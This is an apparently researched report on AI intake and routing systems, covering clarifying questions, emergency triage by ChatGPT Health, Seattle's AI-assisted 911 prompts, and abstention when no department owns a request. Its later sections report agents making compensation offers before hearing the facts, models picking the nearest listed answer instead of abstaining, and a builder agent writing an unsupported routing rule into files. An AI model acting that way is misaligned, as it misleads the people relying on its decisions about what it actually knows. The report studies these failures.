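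Dong and colleagues tested their procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and stopping at a confidence threshold chosen for that task. The procedure lost to the best alternative in a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis when the penalty for each question was at its two highest levels. At the highest level, it would have done better to ask nothing. The language model estimated how much each answer would help, so a model that overestimates the value of its questions will ask too many.

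Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *From Questions to Decisions* that models choose questions poorly on their own. They built 43 planning tasks in which an operator knew facts missing from the agent's records. Only some of these facts changed the best plan, though the others sounded just as important. In a ride-scheduling task, for example, it mattered that vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, but not that vehicle 2 had to be back by 10:40. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't.

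The same task shows a weakness in the stopping rule. Learning about the 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference on its own, but it did once the agent knew the other hidden facts. A procedure that values each question separately could therefore fail to ask about the limit and stop too early. In intake, a designer who knows that two facts matter only together can have the system ask for both in one question.

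The most useful question is often an obvious one. TickIt, a system at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing service, reads support chats and decides after each new message whether to escalate the case and to which team. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *TickIt* that it wrongly escalated some cases because customers had not said which product they were using. "Multiple instances have encountered errors" may describe a serious failure if the instances are GPU servers, but it often means only that some retries failed if they are batch data jobs. The customer knows which product it is and can say so in seconds.

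TickIt reads only the conversation, so its designers tell the model to identify the product from the text. That is sensible when the text contains the name, but otherwise someone has to ask which product the person means. Between August and December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012. Staff rated 472 of those escalations and judged about 81% appropriate. The ratings cover only cases that TickIt escalated, so they don't measure how often it missed serious cases.

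A fixed limit on questions is a cruder way to stop. *Getting in the Door* (2024) describes a legal-aid intake tool that assesses whether an applicant qualifies and can ask up to ten follow-up questions. It then gives its decision, warns that the decision may be wrong, and provides a website and phone number for a full intake. Such a limit is a useful safeguard against endless questioning, but it still allows unnecessary questions after an earlier answer has settled the matter.

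### Agents that question people before deciding

The British bank NatWest has built an agent that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial language model whose instructions set out the bank's policies and the order in which to investigate. It asks targeted questions, summarises the facts, and classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. Broadly, the right team depends on whether the customer made the payment and, if so, whether someone tricked them into it or they have a disagreement with a seller. These facts are usually easier to learn from the customer than from the payment record.

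The "inconclusive" label lets the agent abstain. A second model checks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to end the conversation, and directs those customers to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line. In tests, its precision and recall for these handovers were above 90%, so it made few needless handovers and missed few necessary ones.

The bank had no labelled chat logs, so the researchers built "digital twins", simulated customers based on transcripts of real phone calls and the matching case records. In about 3,000 such cases, classification accuracy was 20.0% to 30.6% higher than with the bank's old phone menu, depending on the language model. When the bank's specialists tested the agent, the gain was 16.0%. Atreya and colleagues call the agent deployed, but they report no results from live customers and don't give the error rates behind the gains. Neither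 test shows how much the questions contributed, since a system that understood free text would probably have beaten a phone menu without asking any.

Simulated customers may also be too helpful. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions and compared them with a language model in the same role. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the model's. The participants were not distressed bank customers, but the difference is large enough that the lower NatWest figure is the safer guide.

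Customers who complain also tend to tell their story in pieces. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, which tests how agents handle this. Its 2,500 scenarios come from real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, retailers, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. The agent starts with the company's record and an opening complaint. A simulated customer knows everything that happened and reveals it gradually, depending on how the agent responds. A language model then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 on how fairly the agent treated the customer, ran the process and settled the matter.

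Agents tended to offer compensation before they understood the complaint. In the three models whose timing the researchers measured, customers had revealed on average only 19% to 26% of the relevant facts when the agent made its first offer. Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply 92% of the time. An early offer is much like a routing guess, because both settle the case before the agent understands it. All three scores improved when the researchers gave agents the full story at the start, so failure to gather information explains at least part of the problem.

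A written procedure for handling complaints raised GPT-5's average score from 3.45 to 3.92 and improved the other three models in that test by similar amounts. Extra training on well-handled conversations raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 2.95 to 3.58 and nearly halved the compensation it offered. A city could write a similar procedure for intake, listing the few facts that determine which institution is responsible for each type of request. ServiceBench doesn't compare the models with human staff, so it can't show whether people would wait longer before making an offer.

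### The burden on people least able to answer

A common objection to clarifying questions is that they are hardest on people who are distressed, unused to the technology, or not fluent in the system's language. Zhou and colleagues' findings in Atlanta offer some support for this. Residents had to describe their problem, choose the closest match from a long list, often over several rounds, and start again if they made a mistake. One asked, "Why do I have to play 50 questions to get my garbage collected?" Another said that neighbours who use technology less send texts asking for someone to file reports for them. That gets the problem reported, but the person filing may not know the answer to a follow-up question.

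The Atlanta chatbot matched keywords, and a newer language model would probably need fewer rounds. But 11 of the 16 interviewees had used 311 more than five times, and most were interested in civic affairs, so the study probably missed the people who find the service hardest to use. More capable models can also create barriers. NatWest's agent blocks messages that aren't in English, and the agents in ServiceBench often failed to take the initiative when a customer was passive.

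An average dropout rate can hide this burden. If a third of the people in some group give up, asking them takes 16.7 minutes per request, slightly more than guessing. Accuracy figures won't show the problem because they include only people who answered. To find it, a city would need to compare how many people start and finish a request in each language and channel.

This is a good argument against compulsory questions but a weaker one against asking at all, because without a question the same people may wait days while the wrong department holds their request. Dong and colleagues recommend letting users decline a question and proceed without answering it. An intake system should accept "I don't know" as an answer and send the request to a person.

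### When people misdescribe the problem

Another objection is that the answers may be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that TickIt could escalate needlessly when customers exaggerated a problem and could miss a serious failure when they described it blandly. If residents are right about the source of the smell only 80% of the time, their answer makes the probability either 86% for the sewer department or 73% for the housing inspectors. Both are below the 87.5% needed to route without a check, so the system should go to the reviewer anyway, and the question adds 2 minutes without avoiding the review. If no reviewer is available, asking is still better than guessing, at 10 minutes compared with 16.

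These percentages combine the answer with what the system already knew. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember their users' preferences, analyses a question that carries a fixed penalty for asking and whose answer may be wrong. It shows that combining the answer with earlier evidence is, on average, at least as accurate as using the answer alone. For example, suppose maps and past complaints make it 90% likely that the sewer department is responsible. If a resident who is right 80% of the time points to the housing inspectors, the sewer department is still 69% likely to be responsible. The system should treat the disagreement as a reason to check rather than simply overwrite its earlier estimate.

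The system should ask residents what they have observed and leave the diagnosis to the department. Residents can say where a smell is strongest or whether water is coming up through a drain. They are less likely to know whether the main sewer is blocked, so they may guess if they have to choose between "sewer backup" and "plumbing problem" on a form.

The intake system also causes some misdescriptions. One Atlanta resident correctly described a sidewalk problem but had to report it as a street problem because the chatbot would not otherwise open a case. Adding "none of these" to the list of options and keeping the resident's original words with the request would give a reviewer a chance to notice the error.

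## Urgent requests whose owner is unknown

An intake system should judge how urgent a request is before it works out who owns it, and act on that judgement without waiting for an owner. Suppose someone reports a cable hanging over a pavement and sparking. It might belong to the electricity company, the city's street-lighting department or a telephone company. The caller can't tell which, and a reviewer might need an hour to find out, but someone can close the pavement before anyone knows who owns the cable.

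The rule makes sense only if delay does more harm than a wasted response, the system can recognise urgency from the first message, and somebody can respond at once.

The first premise can be put in numbers. Under-triage means rating a request as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Let u be the chance that a request is urgent, H the harm if an urgent request has to wait, and W the cost of responding at once to a request that could have waited. Waiting has an expected cost of u × H, and responding at once has an expected cost of (1 − u) × W. The system should therefore respond at once when

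u > W / (W + H)

If H is 50 times W, the threshold is 1/51, so even a 2% chance of an emergency justifies a response. The formula resembles the threshold rule for routing on a guess, but it doesn't include the chance of naming the right owner, so a system that has no idea who owns the cable should still send someone.

H is small for most requests to a 311 line. If a clogged catch basin has an eight-day target, spending an hour finding the right department does almost no harm. The rule matters for only a small share of requests, so its usefulness depends heavily on whether the system can identify them.

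### Recognising an emergency from one message

Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine, where clinical guidelines give researchers a standard to score against. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for consumers, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested how well the assistant judged urgency.

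Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. The researchers ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency in each of the 960 responses. Three physicians had set the correct levels beforehand, and half the vignettes had a single right answer.

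| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), each time advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 83 of the 128 responses to cases that needed only monitoring at home, usually by one level, and sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

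The 52% figure rests on four vignettes about two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses, and these made up most of the 33 under-triaged responses. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), it under-triaged none of 128 responses. Including those would lower the rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the tool misses real emergencies, because the researchers didn't choose conditions in proportion to how common they are.

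The contrast between conditions is more informative than the average. A suspected stroke is an emergency from its first sign, whereas an asthma attack often becomes one because it worsens or doesn't respond to treatment. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of poor ventilation, but reasoned that this didn't prove respiratory failure.

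City services probably have a similar divide. One report of a gas smell is enough to show that it's urgent, but a crack in a wall may be urgent only because it has doubled in width since yesterday. For problems like the crack, an intake system should ask whether things are getting worse. It should also reassess the urgency each time the person makes contact, since a second call about the same crack is new evidence.

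When the physicians accepted either of the two most urgent levels, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent one 72.7% of the time. By the formula above, a system that can't decide between "today or tomorrow" and "now" should usually choose "now". In cases where two levels were acceptable, the share of responses that shifted to a different level rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when the message included reassurance from family or friends. About half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Intake systems that take reports from neighbours or relatives will often receive similar reassurance.

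ChatGPT Health was erratic in displaying its crisis banner, which links to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained symptoms alone and in none when the researchers added normal test results. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. Showing a phone number has almost no downside, so W is close to zero and there is hardly any reason to withhold it. A fixed rule that shows the number whenever someone mentions suicidal thoughts would be cruder but more dependable than a model's judgement.

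### How the form of the answer changes the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the 52% reflects how Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the test. The original prompt required the tool to answer with one of four letters and a confidence score, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. People don't usually talk to a chatbot like that. Fraile Navarro's group ran the reference version of all 60 vignettes through six other models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

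They used four formats. The first was the original prompt, and the second was the same prompt without the instructions about how to answer. For the other two, they rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and had the model answer freely in one and with a single letter in the other. The table shows the results for the four emergency vignettes and for all 60.

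| Wording | Answer | Under-triage, 4 emergency vignettes | Acceptable answers, all 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all original instructions | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 21% | 84.4% |

Two language models converted the free-text answers to the four-level scale. They were instructed to score the main recommendation and disregard any conditions attached to it. They scored every under-triaged answer in the 50% row as "within 24–48 hours", but the answers were usually more urgent than that label suggests. For ketoacidosis with symptoms only, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them.

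Of the 720 free-text answers to the patient-style messages, 60% advised more urgent care depending on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% included at least one direct question. In ordinary use, the patient could reply and the model could revise its advice. The test ended after one message, so it scored the model's first reply as its final decision.

But requiring models to answer with a letter doesn't always produce better results. In an earlier experiment with their own asthma scenario, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran each model 25 times per format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash chose it 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. The letter format produced failures in this experiment and removed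 them in the other, which is good evidence that a single format can't measure how safely a model triages.

The reply refutes the idea that AI models in general under-triage about half of emergencies. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health avoids this problem, because the group couldn't test that product, which OpenAI doesn't offer in Australia. The group also ran only one of the 16 versions of each vignette. In the data released with the original study, ChatGPT Health made one error on that version of the four emergencies, in the asthma case with measurements. All six other models received exactly the same prompt and chose the emergency department in both runs, so the format alone can't explain the error. The reply also doesn't address ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which tests of other models can't assess.

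Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that, because each format produced a new response, their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Some of the disagreement is medical. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay the cases ChatGPT Health under-triaged. A physician who audited a small sample for the reply disagreed that the asthma patient needed to go to an emergency department immediately. If that physician is right, most of the original headline finding no longer holds, but one auditor's opinion is weak evidence against a label that three physicians assigned from guidelines.

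An intake system usually has to fill in a priority field, so its task is closer to the letter format than to a chat. Combining a patient's own wording with a forced choice did best across all 60 vignettes, which is mildly encouraging. If the advice is conditional, such as "be seen today, or go to the emergency department if the reading is high", the system should record the higher priority until the reading arrives. Otherwise someone who never replies, perhaps because they have become too ill, stays at the lower priority.

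The wording of the instructions matters too. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone had to see the patient, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable answers for 90.0% of vignettes, the highest score in the paper, though from a single run. The distinction is also useful for a city, where a serious problem such as a failing retaining wall may be safe to leave until morning if nobody can get near it.

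### Later tests and the NHS checker

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) avoids some of these problems. The benchmark put 150 respiratory questions to three consumer chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots answered in ordinary prose, and respiratory physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer compared it with a range of acceptable advice. Fifty of the questions described situations that called for an ambulance or an immediate trip to an emergency department. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of those, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11.

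Those results are much better than 33 in 64, though the cases differ too much for a direct comparison. Fifty questions is also a small sample, and 4 errors in 50 are compatible with a true error rate from about 3% to 19%. Even at 3%, a service that relied on the chatbot alone would give about 30 of every 1,000 people with respiratory emergencies advice that wasn't urgent enough.

When Xiao and colleagues repeated the same questions about ten days later, ChatGPT-5.5 gave answers with consistent clinical content for 94.0% of them and Grok 4.1 for 84.7%. The companies may have changed the chatbots in between. Either way, two people with the same symptoms could get different advice, so testing a service's triage only once, at launch, isn't enough.

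NHS 111 online, the symptom checker of England's health service, by contrast follows fixed rules. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) compared it with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten invented cases, five of them emergencies. Each tool got nine right. NHS 111's one error was to arrange a nurse's call instead of sending a patient to hospital with acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. Both AI tools caught all five emergencies but sent a patient with a kidney infection to the emergency department when a family doctor could have treated it.

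The comparison can't rank the tools because one author wrote and classified its ten cases, and each was run only once. Brown also scored answers generously, counting only the most urgent course of action when a tool offered several. Gemini therefore got credit for an ectopic pregnancy case although it had also suggested less urgent options. Under the same rule, many of the conditional answers in the Macquarie test would have counted as correct.

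The checker's order of steps is more useful for intake than its score. NHS 111 flagged three of the five emergencies before asking any questions, because its opening page tells people with chest pain, signs of a stroke or sudden confusion to call 999. The other seven cases took between 8 and 22 questions. A city could start its own intake with a similar list covering sparks, a smell of gas, someone trapped, and water near electrical equipment. A fixed list will miss an asthma attack that is slowly getting worse, but a language model might catch some of those cases. The two methods fail on different cases, so a service has good reason to use both and to respond if either flags an emergency.

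### Who can respond at once

The third premise is easiest to satisfy where a general responder exists. When the sulphurous smell woke residents of the building in New York, the fire department came without knowing whose sewer was blocked, because it responds to possible gas leaks whatever their cause. Few city departments work that way, and the law may forbid it, as it does for repairs to private pipes in Oklahoma City. If only one company can shut off a leaking gas main, someone has to identify that company as part of the emergency response.

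A city that has no default responder for these requests can name one in advance. The responder's authority can be limited to removing immediate danger and need not cover the full repair. Jordan's Principle, a Canadian rule on services for First Nations children, handles a similar problem by requiring the first government contacted to pay first and resolve any dispute over responsibility afterward. The temporary responder also has to leave the request open, because an agency must still take responsibility for the underlying problem, as with the sewer backup in New York after the firefighters left.

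### Seattle's prompts for callers who can wait

Seattle uses AI to identify emergency callers who may not need an ambulance straight away. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, describes a program from the Danish company Corti that listens to all of the city's 911 medical calls. Since December 2023, it has displayed a message to the dispatcher when a call seems suitable for a nurse line in Texas run by the city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response. Dispatchers can ignore the message without penalty. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send a car to take the caller to a clinic, or order an ambulance.

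In a 2024 news release from Corti, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% rise in transfers to the nurse line, which the department later corrected to 32%. Neither figure measures whether the prompts work, because transfers would also rise if dispatchers stopped sending ambulances to people who needed them. In May 2026 the department had no figures on callers' outcomes to share. Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but they didn't. He nevertheless said the system had proved it could work and the next step was to use it on more serious calls.

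Corti's software was used earlier to detect cardiac arrest during emergency calls. In Danish research, it did so faster than dispatchers, but with more false positives. A false cardiac alert wastes an ambulance trip, whereas a mistaken nurse-line prompt may leave someone who needs an ambulance waiting for one. The cardiac alert should therefore appear on slight suspicion, and the nurse-line prompt only when an emergency is very unlikely. If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip, the prompt should appear only when the chance of an emergency is below 2%.

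Fire officials stress that the dispatcher makes the final decision. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) quotes Councilmember Rob Saka, who welcomed this, as saying that people must stay involved from end to end. This is a safeguard, but if the prompts caused the 32% rise, they are changing many of the dispatchers' decisions. A reviewer would have to compare outcomes for callers with and without a prompt to know whether the changes helped. Officials told the council that the University of Washington is evaluating the program.

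In September 2026, the council objected mainly to what happens after the transfer, as Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. AMR generally faces penalties if its ambulances don't arrive promptly. But when the nurse line opened in 2022, the fire department exempted ambulances ordered by its nurses from the time standards and the tracking. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the committee that because these calls are lower-level emergencies, "they are now out of our system." Councilmember Bob Kettle replied that residents want to know whether someone will come and how long it will take. He wants the city to track the waits and consider setting time limits, as some other cities with nurse lines do. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract ends.

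The exemption makes an under-triage error much harder to correct. Pamela Hogan, who was 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022 after a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, although she called 911 back several times. According to her estate's lawsuit, she later died without receiving care. EMS1's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* (2026) reports that AMR has settled the case on confidential terms. Her death came before the AI prompts, so it is evidence about the nurse line they send callers to, not about the prompts themselves. Kettle pointed out that the city can't know whether her wait was unusual, because it no longer measures such waits. More transfers put more callers at that risk, even if the program judges calls as well as a dispatcher does.

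Critics also object that the city told callers nothing and held no public review for more than two years. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) says that a city technology officer warned the fire department in 2019 that AI on medical calls posed equity risks, and recommended that it plan to share details with the public. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) lists accents, disabilities and race among the concerns in the officer's memo, and reports that experts want the city to suspend the program until it has completed a public evaluation. Scoggins told the council that the program responds to a caller's words, pace and tone. An accent or a speech disability could plausibly affect all three, so an evaluation should compare error rates between groups of callers, which takes a large sample. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant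 difference by race in ChatGPT Health's answers, but their data were compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients from 8 points lower to 14 points higher than for white patients.

### What over-triage costs

Scoggins defended the nurse line by saying that the city has limited units and a fast-growing number of calls. This is the best argument against responding to every slight suspicion. In the formula, W is the cost of one wasted response, but when crews are scarce, that response can also delay help for someone else's emergency.

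Suppose a city receives 1,000 requests a day, of which 20 are emergencies. Its system flags 19 of the emergencies, but also one in ten of the other requests, so 98 of the 117 flagged requests are false alarms. To prevent delay, the city sends a crew to every flagged request. Three crews are on duty around the clock, and each visit takes half an hour on average. In the standard queueing model, the average wait for a crew is about 36 minutes, for real emergencies and false alarms alike. Without the false alarms, it would be a few seconds. The numbers are invented, but they show how this policy can delay the response to real emergencies.

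A false-alarm rate of one in ten may be optimistic. When ChatGPT Health had only symptoms to go on, as a phone line or web form usually does, it over-triaged 95% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home. The damage was limited because it mostly recommended a doctor's appointment and never an emergency department. In an older British study cited by Brown, eTriage, a tool that patients fill in themselves at hospital, over-triaged 59.2% of patients compared with nurses and still under-triaged 10.1%. Its agreement with the nurses was only slightly better than chance. A service therefore can't assume that accepting more false alarms will eliminate missed emergencies. Once most requests carry a high priority, the priority also no longer helps staff decide whom to see first.

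If urgent requests skip the search for an owner, residents who are tired of waiting may start describing every request as urgent, and those who know the system best will probably do it first.

Phoning people before sending a crew relieves much of this pressure. In the same example, suppose a staff member phones each person whose request the system flags, and the calls average three minutes. The 117 calls take just under six hours a day, and the average wait for a call is about a minute. If the staff member judges correctly, a real emergency loses about four minutes instead of 36. That is still too long for a cardiac arrest or for someone trapped in rising water, so a crew should leave immediately, without a call, when a request shows any of a short list of unmistakable signs. For other requests, the staff member needs the authority to dispatch a crew but doesn't need to know which department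 will eventually do the repair.

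## Why AI agents name an owner when there is none

After a crew has dealt with any immediate danger, someone still has to find out which department is responsible for the problem, and sometimes none is. Routing software handles this case badly because a typical classifier scores each department on its list and scales the scores to add up to 100%. If it gives the sewer department 90%, the other departments share the remaining 10%, which leaves nothing for the possibility that no department is responsible. The 90% is therefore the probability that the sewer department is responsible, assuming that one of the listed departments is. The closed-list error is to ignore that assumption and treat the 90% as the overall probability that the sewer department is responsible.

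To get the plain chance, the system has to multiply by the chance that any listed department is responsible:

P(sewer department is the owner) = P(sewer department, if any on the list) × P(any on the list)

If a department scores 90% but there is a 20% chance that no department is responsible, the true probability that it is the right one is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. That is below the 0.875 needed to route on a guess in the earlier example, so the request should go to a person. With the same score, anything above about a 3% chance that no department is responsible brings the probability below the threshold.

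A city's usual tests probably won't reveal this mistake. Cities tend to train and test classifiers on closed requests, each of which is labeled with a department, even if that department closed the request because it wasn't responsible for the matter. A classifier can therefore score 95% on such a test and still name an owner for every request that has none.

### Detecting requests outside the list

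Chatbot researchers call the task of spotting such requests out-of-scope detection. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues built a widely used test for it, now called CLINC150, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). It has 22,500 queries that fit one of 150 categories, such as checking a bank balance, and 1,200 that fit none. BERT, a leading language model of the time, put about 96% of the in-scope queries in the right category, but no method they tested caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

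Larson and colleagues tried adding a 151st category for everything else, rejecting queries whose highest category score was low, and using a separate classifier to decide first whether a query was in scope. None of these methods was reliable. A catch-all category is hard to train because its queries share no subject. Collecting examples was also difficult, since only about 69% of the queries people wrote to be out of scope actually were.

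Lee (2026), in *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, measured what happens when a router can't return "nothing". The router served a device with 70 built-in actions, and Lee wrote 600 requests for it in Korean and English. For 150 of them, the right response was to pass the request to a server. A keyword search that always returned the nearest action chose an action for 134 of them. When Lee added a gate, a separate component that first decided whether any action applied, the number fell to 12.

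Calibrating the scores didn't have the same effect. Lee built one version of the gate from the search scores and the length of the request. Given one reworded request that the device could handle and one that was outside its list, this gate ranked them correctly about 70% of the time, both before and after calibration, because calibration changes the scores but barely changes their order. A gate that used a small language model to compare meanings ranked them correctly 81% of the time. For a city, calibration could turn a misleading 90% into an accurate 72%, but then every request with that score would go to a person, so the city would still need a gate to tell which of those requests lack an owner.

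Newer language models are better at this. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave the CLINC150 queries to Claude Haiku 4.5 with a list of the categories and permission to answer "out of scope". It identified 85.6% of the out-of-scope queries without any training examples, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they had trained on the data. However, some of those queries are plainly unrelated to the categories, such as a question about how the user's sports teams are doing. A city request without an owner, such as a complaint about a cooking smell, can sound almost the same as one with an owner, such as a complaint about a sewer smell.

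### Why models guess when they could abstain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations to the way developers train and test models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and abstaining earns zero. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in Nature by the same group, makes the same argument. A city that judges its router only by the share of requests it sends to the right department creates the same incentive to guess.

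Like *UtilityBench*, other tests have found that more capable models aren't necessarily better at abstaining. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions with missing details, false premises or no known answer, and found that larger models were hardly better than small ones. Abstention fell by an average of 24% in two models that developers had trained further to reason step by step. Those models are now old, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models abstained worse than ordinary ones, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models identified the missing information early but often answered anyway. Rewarding them for efficient reasoning improved their abstention.

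In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the test most like choosing from a closed list of departments. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with the option "I abstain from answering". They then replaced the right answer with another wrong answer, so that abstaining was the only correct choice. Abstention rose by just 5.05 percentage points on average. The table shows four of the models.

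| Model | Abstained with the right answer listed | Abstained with it removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |

Only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 were large enough to rule out chance. When the right answer was listed, Astra answered 37% of the time, and the published scores imply that about 92% of those answers were right. It still answered 26% of the time when the right answer was removed, and all of those answers were wrong. Even a model that usually answers only when it has good grounds will often choose the closest option listed when the right one is missing.

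The questions were obscure, and no expert checked them. A model may do better when it is given the relevant rules, as a routing agent should be. But the tendency to answer also appears with questions about public services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions drawn from a set of 22,066 about British government services and found that they seldom abstained. The questions all had answers on the government's website, so answering wasn't wrong in itself, but the models' reliability varied too much to justify answering nearly everything.

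### What happened when a company's records left out the owner

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that did have a company's rules to work from. A coding agent, the "builder", receives a company's internal documents and team chats, a description of its ticketing software, and a few example tickets. It uses these to write a customer support agent, including its instructions, notes and code. The researchers then take the original documents away, and the support agent handles new tickets from simulated customers using only what the builder kept. A program checks the final state of each ticket and fails it if any field is wrong.

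A city that sets up an intake agent must do much the same, because someone has to turn manuals, old emails and organisation charts into instructions. The study compared seven builder models from five companies. All the support agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so differences between them came from what the builders had written.

In one part of the study, the researchers kept 67 tickets fixed and varied the records of Redwood Inference, a fictional company that sells access to language models. Adding outdated drafts or irrelevant pages did little harm to accuracy. Deleting the decisive clauses from two rules did the most harm, lowering the pass rate by a median of 15 percentage points.

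One deleted clause specified which team handles requests to export audit logs, which are records of who did what in a customer's account. In the complete documents, a team called Eng Platform handled exports for hosted customers, and two other teams handled them for customers with dedicated or private systems. After the deletion, the procedure listed the owners as an open item, "pending platform ownership update". The support agent was supposed to leave the team field unchanged or hand the ticket to a person.

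Ten tickets depended on this missing information, for a total of 70 attempts across the seven builders. Only eight attempts passed. In 61 attempts, the agent assigned a team without any rule to support it, and in 55 of those it filled in the team after the customer's first message. It assigned Eng Platform in 57 of the 61, and in 17 of those 57 it also named the platform team to the customer.

All seven builders had written a routing line for audit exports into their agent's files before the conversation, so the support agents didn't make up the owner during it. One builder, Claude Opus 5.5, had found a contact on a page about whom to alert during an incident and matched it to a team in the ticketing software. But the people who get called when audit logging breaks don't necessarily handle export requests. The support agent saw only the finished line, which looked like any other rule, so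 asking it how confident it was would probably not have exposed the mistake. The split between builder and agent also makes it harder to say who was at fault.

Of the eight passes, six came from agents built by Gemini 4 Carbon and two from agents built by GPT-6.1 Sol. These agents hadn't noticed the gap either. They passed because they put off routing until they had collected all the facts, and in its own notes, Carbon still routed hosted customers' exports to Eng Platform. The passes are therefore not evidence that any of the agents could recognise a missing owner.

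The 70 attempts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they came from seven builds, each tested once, and five of those builds failed all ten tickets. GPT-5.6 Sol may have added to the failures, since it almost never abstained in the Arctic test, but it can't be the whole explanation because seven different builder models wrote an owner into the files. The guess had some basis, since Eng Platform owned these requests for hosted customers under the deleted rule, and some of the 57 tickets may have reached the right team. But even a lucky guess hides the gap, and the next request from a customer with a private system goes to the same team.

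*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) raises a more general objection to tests like this. If a policy doesn't cover a case, more than one action may be defensible, and a test that accepts only one will count reasonable choices as errors. Human employees can also draw on their knowledge of the institution or ask a supervisor, which agents often can't. The objection is weaker here because the agents could pass either by leaving the field alone or by handing over the ticket, and the documents marked the question as open.

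### Acting before the customer has finished

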